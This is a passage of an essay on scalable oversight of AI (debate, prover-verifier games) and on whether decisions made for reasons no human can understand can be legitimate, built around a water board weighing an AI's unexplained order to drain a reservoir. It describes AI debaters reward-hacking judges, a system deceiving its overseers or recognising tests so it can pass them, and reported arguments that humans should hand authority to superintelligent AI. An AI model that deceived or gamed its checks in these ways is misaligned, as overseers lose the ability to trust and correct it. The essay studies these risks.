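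The 1,000 signs of a failing dam are a favorable case, because the board could discard 100 of them and the rest would still multiply the odds by more than 7,000. The board could then rely on a sample, unless the errors had a common cause. But the signs may not simply add up. A wet patch might matter only when the wind is from the north and a certain gauge has been falling, and other signs might depend on other combinations. The board could then check that each sign was present and still not know how the signs combined to justify the order. Irving and colleagues say that debate can combine evidence perfectly when a simple operation like addition is enough, but that it isn't clear whether debate can do so in general.

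### Small errors in long arguments

If an argument has 10,000 steps and each has an independent 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that every step is correct is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.005 percent. On average, ten steps will be wrong. Human judgment is rarely 99.9 percent reliable. In some of the physics debates, the judge had to be at least 99 percent sure of individual steps to side with the honest debater, a requirement Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. If each step has a 99 percent chance of being correct, even a 30-step argument has only about a 74 percent chance of containing no errors.

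A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. If it catches 999 of every 1,000 errors, the 10,000-step argument has about a 99 percent chance of having no errors left. Computers can provide this kind of check for mathematics. But when people check each other's judgments, they often make the same mistakes, and a deceptive system would exploit those mistakes.

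The other reply is that an argument about a dam doesn't usually need every step to be right. Engineers who reach the same conclusion from the gauges, the rock samples and the history of the site can be wrong about one of these and still be right about the dam. A layered explanation could therefore be reliable with ten errors in it, or even a thousand, as long as its conclusion did not depend on a single chain of steps. Prover-estimator debate has the same stability requirement, which rules out long arguments in which each step depends on the one before.

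### Training models to be easy to check

Even a short solution can be hard to check if the model isn't rewarded for making it readable. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, rewarded a language model only for getting grade-school mathematics problems right. Its answers improved, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions than with those from before this training.

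Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model through a game with a much smaller one, the verifier:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The larger model, the prover, gets one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role, for incorrect ones that do.
3. The verifier trains again, now with the prover's new solutions among its examples, and the game repeats.

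Over several rounds, people became better and faster at judging the helpful solutions, although only the small model had taken part in the training. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as those the prover had written before the game, and more of them were right. They were still right less often than solutions from a model trained only for correctness, and Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. The sneaky prover's mistakes also became subtler, and a pilot study with some design flaws suggested that people got worse at spotting them.

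The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but at a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out poor settings as the cause, but they suspect that a verifier can be too weak for verification to be possible at all. If so, a superintelligence might be unable to make some of its solutions checkable by us, even if it tried. One experiment with school arithmetic is only slight evidence for this.

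They also distinguish a legible solution from an explanation of how the model reasoned. A legible solution lets a reader check whether the answer is right, whatever process produced it, so it can justify the answer well without faithfully explaining how the model reached it. The same is true of debate. Barnes and Christiano note that even an honest debater may have to defend a belief with an argument quite unlike the reasoning that led to it.

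### How well people judge debates

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked 507 people to choose between a true and a false statement about subjects they were unlikely to know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the subject. Two copies of a language model then debated, one arguing for each statement. For comparison, some people instead questioned a single copy of the model, which was instructed to argue for either the true or the false statement.

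| What people did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, then voted in groups, with confident votes counting more | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from reading a debate and from weighted voting were statistically significant, but the gain on related questions was not. After reading a debate, people still chose the false statement about 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each debater had only three turns of up to 100 words, so the debates fell far short of a full layered explanation, and longer ones might have helped more.

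People did better in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judging claims about COVID-19 with 70.1 percent accuracy after a debate. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5 percent. But comparing debate with an adviser who has to defend a false answer half the time can make debate look better than it is. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which none of several kinds of assistance did better overall than simply asking a modern model for its opinion. According to the paper, no published test with human judges was known in which any such method had done better.

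*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that the style of an argument also affects people's verdicts, whichever side is right. AI judges have similar weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which one model solved mathematics problems, another criticized the solutions, and a third decided whether they were correct. Adding the critic recovered about 45 percent of the accuracy lost by training on a judge's verdicts instead of the true answers. But the critic also learned to use capital letters and announce catastrophic, irrefutable flaws, and the researchers had to limit the length of its criticism to stop it from misleading the judge.

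None of these judges faced anything far more intelligent than themselves. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate helped an AI judge only if the judge was already capable enough. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that in an earlier study of four oversight games, debate worked best of the four at a given gap in ability, but success fell in all of them as the overseen system grew stronger. These results are somewhat encouraging for the water board if its system is a little better than its engineers, but less so if it is vastly better.

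### Following every step

If the board could check any statement in the explanation and always found it correct, it would have good reason to believe that the reservoir should be empty, but it might still not understand why. Similarly, a judge could find out whether a chess endgame position is a win by watching two perfect players finish the game, but would learn as little about the 517-move win as the grandmasters did from the tables.

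Irving and colleagues discuss a judge who has to check a mathematical proof full of unfamiliar words. Even with no idea what a functor is, the judge can see that if every functor has only one left adjoint, and there is only one forgetful functor, then there is only one left adjoint of the forgetful functor. The judge follows this step only in the sense of seeing that it is valid. Irving and colleagues also imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can understand only three in a row at a time. The theory still works for such a judge, though they suspect that people would find judging this way unnatural and make more mistakes.

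A layered explanation can do better than this because its upper layers show how the parts fit together. A reader who moves up and down between them may come to see why the April date matters and what would change if the summer were wet. People seem to understand anything large this way, such as a legal code or the design of an aircraft, without holding every detail in mind. But the middle layers have to mean something to people, as Nunn's stages do for the ending of two bishops against a knight. Cutting the 517-move win into ten equal parts would produce a layered explanation, but readers would learn nothing from its top layer.

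### When a step needs a missing concept

All of this assumes that people can judge the pieces at the bottom. Barnes and Christiano thought it plausible that a substantial share of what a model knows could be supported by arguments, perhaps extremely long, in which people could understand each step, but they did not claim this for everything a model knows. In their view, people or models can know something in broadly two ways, by reasoning step by step or by learning patterns from data, and debate is designed for the first. An expert's concepts can shorten an argument, but the expert may trust those concepts because of long experience that can't be broken down into simpler principles.

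Suppose the system's explanation includes the sentence "The river is in state K." If K is shorthand for a complicated combination of flow, temperature and silt, the sentence can be expanded into ordinary statements, and the only problem is length. If K is a concept that people lack and can't build from the ones they have, every more detailed layer of the explanation will mention K again, or something equally foreign, so adding layers will make the explanation longer but no clearer.

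The board could still treat K as the judge treats the functor. Anyone can see that "When the river is in K, a full reservoir is dangerous" and "The river is in K" together imply that a full reservoir is dangerous. It is harder to decide whether the two premises are true. Engineers with a K meter could test the first premise against past data. A layered explanation can reasonably rest on such a track record, but the board still wouldn't know why K is dangerous. Irving and colleagues admit that sophisticated arguments will depend on concepts the judge can't understand, and that a judge can check such concepts only where people have found a way to work with them mechanically.

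Layers would at least show the board which part of the explanation people could not check. If the first two levels had 110 sentences and people could trace all but one of them down to things they could check, the engineers would know which sentence to study, which terms to ask the system to teach them, and which measurements to repeat. They would have nothing to start from if the system refused to explain any of the order.

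## Whether decisions made for inexpressible reasons can be legitimate

Suppose the system explains most of its order in layers, but one sentence of the explanation refers to state K, and nobody can trace that sentence to anything a person could check. The water board has until the end of April to decide. If it opens the gates, the water will cover a farmer's spring pasture, and several towns will have only the remaining water for the summer. The farmer and the towns might accept that the order is probably right and still deny that anyone may impose it on them for a reason nobody can give.

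### Danaher's argument

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher defines "algocracy" as government that relies on algorithms to collect and organize the information behind its decisions, in ways that limit what people within it can do. He says a public procedure that coerces people has rightful authority over their lives only if it is legitimate. Some philosophers think legitimacy depends only on results, and others think it depends only on the procedure, for instance on whether the people affected can understand it and contribute. Danaher thinks both matter, because someone who cared only about results could justify treating a witness cruelly if this made verdicts more accurate, while a concern for procedure alone could justify a respectful process that clearly led to bad decisions.

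He models his argument on one that the philosopher David Estlund discussed about rule by experts:

1. There are outcomes by which we should judge public procedures, whatever the procedures are like.
2. In any society, some people know better than others how to reach those outcomes.
3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people hold all or most of the power.
4. So procedures are more likely to be legitimate when power is concentrated in an elite that knows best.

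Estlund rejects rule by experts because he thinks a government must be able to justify its procedures with reasons that the people under them can understand. Experts may know more than they can tell, or may be unable to get their reasons across. Danaher thinks algorithms are even more likely to fail in this way, and argues as follows:

1. Legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
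2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.
3. So this reliance threatens legitimacy.

The first premise leaves open how much people have to understand. In some Amazon warehouses, an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so very different products end up side by side. The workers know that this saves space and time, but they can't find anything without directions from the computer. Danaher thinks that such general knowledge is not enough when a government coerces people, so citizens would need to know more about a tax program than that it picks out likely evaders. He says respect for them as moral equals requires letting them examine and criticize the factors the program uses, though not every detail.

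The farmer can learn that the order should leave more water in September, but she can't argue that K doesn't matter on her stretch of the river.

Danaher supports the second premise by citing much the same secrecy and complexity that Burrell described. Better laws and tools could reduce both. But nobody can understand a decision made for a reason beyond human concepts, however good the tools are.

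It is less clear how strictly Danaher means the first premise. The word "must" suggests that nothing can make up for a lack of understanding. But he also weighs it against benefits such as catching more tax evaders, running electricity grids on more renewable power, and perhaps reducing human bias against minorities. If understanding is one good among several, a benefit such as enough water in September could outweigh its loss. His mixed view of legitimacy fits this second reading better, though he doubts that people can keep the benefits and still take part in decisions.

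*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) offers a different objection, that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads a government to violate people's rights or its duties to them. For example, the farmer can't make much use of her right to appeal if she can't find out the grounds for the order. The paper adds that algorithms don't have these duties in the relevant sense, so standards meant for human rulers apply less strongly to them. This doesn't help the board much, because the board opens the gates and has its own duties to the farmer, even if the machine has none.

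The objection does help explain why some opaque decisions seem worse than others. A score that affects a prison sentence, like the one from COMPAS, is about one person, who may need to show that it is wrong. The reservoir order applies one policy to a whole region, and the board can compensate the farmer for her pasture without knowing what K is.

### An expert, a bureaucracy and the machine

People already live under many decisions they couldn't explain. An engineer might tell the board that runs a dam that it can't safely hold a full reservoir, based on a calculation no board member can follow. The board can have another firm check the calculation, and then a third if the first two disagree. The engineer knows this, and so has good reason to be careful.

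A license to build a reservoir might pass through forty offices. One official checks the fish, another the flood maps and another the price of land, and none of them could give the whole reason for the license. But each can state their own part. If the dam later floods a village, investigators can question the officials one by one and discover that the flood office used an old map.

| | Expert | Bureaucracy | Machine acting on K |
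|---|---|---|---|
| Who can state the reason? | The expert | Many officials, each a part | No human |
| Who can test the reason? | Other experts | An inquiry, part by part | No human |
| What can the farmer challenge? | The calculation, if she hires an expert | Any part of it | The aim, the ordinary facts and the results |
| How do people trace a failure? | They check the calculation | They find the office responsible | They compare orders with results |

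The farmer may understand the engineer's calculation no better than she understands K, but she can hire someone independent of the engineer to test it. If a decision were legitimate only when everyone affected could understand the factors behind it, most of modern engineering would be illegitimate. It seems more reasonable to require that some independent people can test the reason and that those affected can get their help. K doesn't meet even this requirement, which Danaher would probably find too weak, since he says that making a system intelligible to trained specialists is not enough for political purposes.

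The three cases can also become harder to tell apart over time. Danaher notes that people may start deferring to a group of experts for a good reason, then forget the reason and keep deferring. A board that has followed the system for eight years could easily do the same.

### Authority without explanation

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz defended a view of authority that doesn't require rulers to explain themselves. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that the normal way to justify an authority is to show that people will do better at acting on the reasons they already have if they follow its directives than if they decide for themselves. Two neighbors who take a dispute to an arbitrator, for instance, agree to act on the decision instead of on their own views. They would lose the benefit of arbitration if they reopened the argument every time they disagreed with the result.

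The board has reason to keep the taps running and the houses dry. On Raz's view, if the board would do this better by obeying the system, the system could have authority over the sluices even though nobody understands K. It would not automatically have authority over anything else, because Raz thought authority could cover some matters and people but not others.

Raz's view still sets limits. The arbitrator should decide by the reasons that apply to the neighbors, and the system should decide by those that apply to the region. The board can check that it does so as long as K matters because it affects taps and floods. If the system recommended draining the reservoir for some good that people could not describe, nobody could tell whose reasons it was serving. Raz also accepted that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well.

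Raz distinguished great mistakes from clear ones, using the example of adding up about thirty numbers. The total might be wrong by thousands, and nobody would know without redoing the sum. But if exactly one number has a fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see the mistake, even if it is tiny. Raz thought an authority's orders might still bind people when it made great mistakes, but perhaps not when it made clear ones, because people can spot those without reviewing all the reasons again. The board could therefore accept the system's authority in general and still refuse an order that would cut off the only hospital. But the board couldn't protect itself in this way against a mistake about K, which might be very large and leave no visible sign.

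So the board needs evidence that it would do better by obeying, and its main evidence is the system's track record. If the system makes one major decision a year, eight years of successes are weak evidence. A system that got 5 percent of such decisions wrong would have a perfect record after eight years about 66 percent of the time (0.95⁸), and one that got 20 percent wrong would do so about 17 percent of the time. The board would need 59 successes in a row to rule out an error rate of 5 percent or more with 95 percent confidence. The system also makes thousands of small adjustments to the sluices, but success with those is weak evidence that it can be trusted to empty a reservoir. Orders that the system can't explain may also differ from those it can explain, so the board should keep a separate record of them.

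### Whether people ask more of machines than of each other

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people hold machines to a higher standard of transparency than they do each other, partly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Juries usually give no reasons. Judges do, but they may be wrong about what influenced them, and nobody demands a record of the activity in a judge's brain. Zerilli and colleagues think that machines should justify their decisions as people do, by giving the aims and considerations that support them, and that regulators shouldn't also demand an account of the machines' inner workings.

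This is a good reply to anyone who would reject a decision only because nobody can follow billions of numerical operations, but it doesn't defend the order to drain the reservoir. The system can state an aim, but it can't give a reason that people could weigh for why an empty reservoir serves that aim. It therefore falls short of the standard that Zerilli and colleagues propose for both people and machines.

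The old dam keeper who felt uneasy and opened the gates couldn't give a reason either, and the board might have been right to trust the keeper. One could argue that it would be prejudice for the board to trust a keeper's unease but not a machine with a better record.

The board has reason to ask for more evidence from the machine than from a keeper, but not to ignore that evidence once it arrives. People know roughly what a keeper can hear and when an experienced person's unease is worth taking seriously. Another keeper could learn to hear the same thing, and an inspector found the seepage the next day. A keeper's mistake also affects only one dam, whereas copies of the same program could make the same mistake on every river at once.

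### "You could not understand"

When the system says no human could understand its reason, the board has at least three other explanations to consider. The system might be refusing to give a reason it could give. It might be wrong about the reservoir or about what people can understand. Or it might be trying to deceive the board about why it wants the reservoir empty. The system could say the same thing in each case, so the board needs evidence from outside the conversation.

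A system that is really unable to explain some of its decisions should fail on particular subjects, regardless of whose interests an explanation would harm. If it instead fails whenever the answer would embarrass the company that built it, but can explain equally difficult matters that embarrass nobody, it is probably refusing. Auditors can look for instructions to withhold information and question a copy of the system that doesn't have them.

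To detect an error, the engineers can ask the system to predict which days will be K days and what will happen to the river on them. It should be able to do this even if it cannot explain K. The engineers can seal these forecasts and later score them against forecasts made without K. They can also test whether another program can learn to recognize K from examples, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero's concepts before teaching them to grandmasters. If the forecasts are no better than those made without K and no other program can learn K, the system may have no good reason.

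Deceit is the hardest to rule out, because accurate forecasts about K don't show why the system gave the order. The engineers could set up cases where they know the true reason is simple but awkward, such as a mistake the system made the week before. If the system says they couldn't understand those reasons either, they should stop believing it when it makes that claim. They could also check who gains from an empty reservoir, and search the system's activations for signs of an aim it hasn't mentioned.

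A passed test is weaker evidence of honesty the more often a deceitful system would pass it too. Suppose the board initially thinks that honest inability and deceit are equally likely, and that an honest system would pass a test 90 percent of the time and a deceitful one 30 percent. After a pass, honest inability is three times as likely as deceit. But if a deceitful system could recognize the test and behave well, it might also pass 90 percent of the time, and after a pass the board should still consider the two equally likely.

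An honest system should also be able to identify which part of its reasoning depends on K, which measurements would change its conclusion, and what it predicts will happen if the board does nothing. Being unable to explain one step is no obvious reason to leave the others unexplained, so explaining nothing counts against the system.

A system might be right that no human could understand its reason for a decision, but the reason could still be a bad one. Even good evidence that the system's claim is honest would not settle whether its reason is good.

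### An unexplained plan against an explained one

Suppose the board compares the system's order with an alternative from its own engineers, who propose to lower the reservoir halfway and can explain why. The board values the system's plan at 100 if it is sound and −100 if it isn't. It values the engineers' plan at 90, and for now treats that as certain. If the chance that the system's plan is unsound is *p*, the plan is worth on average:

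100 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p* = 100 − 200*p*

This is more than 90, making the unexplained plan the better bet, only if *p*, the chance that the plan is unsound, is below 5 percent. At 2 percent the plan is worth 96 on average, and at 10 percent it is worth 80. The board's eight successes are far from enough to show that the chance is below 5 percent.

The threshold depends heavily on these numbers. If failure were worth −1,000 because a town would run out of water, *p* would have to be below 10/1,100, or about 0.9 percent. If failure were worth −100 but the best plan anyone could explain were worth only 40, the board should accept the unexplained one at any risk below 30 percent. The engineers' plan might also fail, even though they can explain it. If it had a 4 percent chance of ending at −100, it would be worth 82.4 on average, and the threshold for the system's plan would rise to 8.8 percent.

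The board could avoid making these estimates by adopting a rule that permits only plans people can explain. Over 100 choices like the original one, the explained plans would be worth 9,000 in total. The unexplained plans would be worth 600 more than that if 2 percent of them were unsound, and 1,000 less if 10 percent were. A board that thought these two rates equally likely would expect to do slightly better with the rule.

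The rule looks worse as machines improve. If only one unexplained plan in 1,000 were unsound, following the rule would mean losing 980 out of a possible 9,980. With a reservoir, that loss might mean dry lawns or failed crops. In medicine, a similar rule could lead to deaths, and the patients who died would never know about the treatment it had excluded.

The rule would also give companies a reason to work on explanations, and nobody could get a plan approved by claiming that it was beyond human understanding. But the rule rewards any explanation the board accepts, whether or not it is faithful. A system that could no longer say "I can't explain this" might learn to tell a plausible story about cracks in the dam. The board would then be worse off, because it would no longer know which orders it didn't understand.

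A strict rule would be hard to defend in an emergency. If every plan people could explain was worth −50, the unexplained plan would be the better bet unless it was more than 75 percent likely to be unsound. But an exception for emergencies would give a deceitful system a reason to claim that there is one. A more useful exception might cover plans the board can reverse. The board could lower the reservoir by a tenth, compare what happens with the system's forecast, and then decide about the rest. This works only if K has some effect that shows up by that point, and if there is time to wait.

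I think the board should start with the rule and relax it as evidence comes in, beginning with decisions where failures do little harm and results come quickly.

### Delegating without understanding

Park worries more about institutions gradually getting used to consequential decisions whose logic nobody can examine than about a single dramatic order. A system that is right often enough becomes indispensable, and he writes that "indispensability without intelligibility is a dangerous bargain." He wants somebody to be able to ask what the system optimized, what evidence it left out, how it might still fail, and whether it answered the question people asked. He also proposes public institutions with their own access to the models, so the people who judge these systems don't depend on the companies that build them.

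The board could answer some of these questions without understanding K, such as whether the system optimized for September's water supply and whether anybody told it about the farmer. The board would have more trouble finding out what evidence was missing, because the engineers can't tell which measurements bear on K without knowing what K is.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose a way to make decision-makers show how much they understand. The person responsible signs a statement that they understand enough to make the decision. They support it by showing that they can explain the matter, reason about it, make predictions, challenge the case for the decision and revise their view. They also list what they do not grasp and say whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues worked through the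 method for a fictional robotics company and for the argument that superintelligence would kill everyone. They designed tests of understanding but haven't yet evaluated how well the tests work.

If the chair of the water board signed such a statement, the list of things not grasped would include K, and K would clearly matter. The chair could still be accountable for deciding to trust the system, because people can understand and dispute the evidence for trusting it. But after a failure, the chair could explain only why the board had trusted the system, and the towns might not accept that as an answer.

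### The dispute of November 2026

AI leaders argued about a much larger version of this choice in November 2026. On November 18, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, published *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from his lecture at Harvard. The essay gives his own views, not necessarily the company's. In the lecture, he urged people to reject the industry's assumption that AI will take increasing control of companies and governments. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports him saying that people share this assumption because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

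*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argue that once an AI can demonstrably prevent disasters better than any person, keeping humans in control becomes irrational or even unethical. Similarly, they say, people should drive much less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both spoken publicly against giving up human control.

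The comparison with self-driving cars is reasonable but limited. These cars drive millions of miles and everyone agrees on what a crash is, so researchers can compare their crash rates with those of human drivers. Large public decisions are rarer, people disagree about what counts as success, and nobody can observe what would have happened that summer with a full reservoir.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports his view that neither efficiency nor security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination." He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Earlier in the year, he had said that people would want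 to turn over "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI, but that in many cases they should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. This second claim resembles Raz's point that people should decide some matters for themselves. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that he also accused rivals of using slogans about human control without changing what they build, and that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed.

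In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Connor Williams (2026) argues that readers can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks Amodei's disavowal matches what he has consistently said in public. But Mowshowitz doubts that any of the companies has a stable alternative to a handover, and says that every plan he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. He discusses a proposal by the researcher Boaz Barak to keep people in control by using AI to monitor other AI. The proposal would require a limit on the pace of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set.

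The water system shows why tasks are hard to separate from government. Opening and closing sluices is a task, much like driving. But ordering the reservoir drained also means deciding that the farmer loses her pasture and that certain towns bear the risk of a dry summer. People are still governing if they choose the aims, decide who should bear which risks, measure the results in their own terms and can go back to running the dam themselves. None of this requires them to understand K. They lose control if they must rely on the system to define a good result, or if nobody is left who can run the dam without it.

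In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) asks what part most people's consent would play in a handover to AI. Her main example is the writer Scott Alexander's suggestion that, once people were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned with them, they could ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit." She doubts anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent enough for this.

Consent to something narrower seems possible. Patients agree to take medicines even when nobody fully understands how they work, because the medicines have been through trials and doctors can stop the treatment. The towns could similarly vote to let the board follow unexplained orders up to a certain level of risk, with compensation for people like the farmer and another vote every few years. The voters would understand what they were agreeing to, even though they didn't understand K. Each new vote would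 be a real choice only if the region had kept enough engineers, records and spare water to manage without the system.
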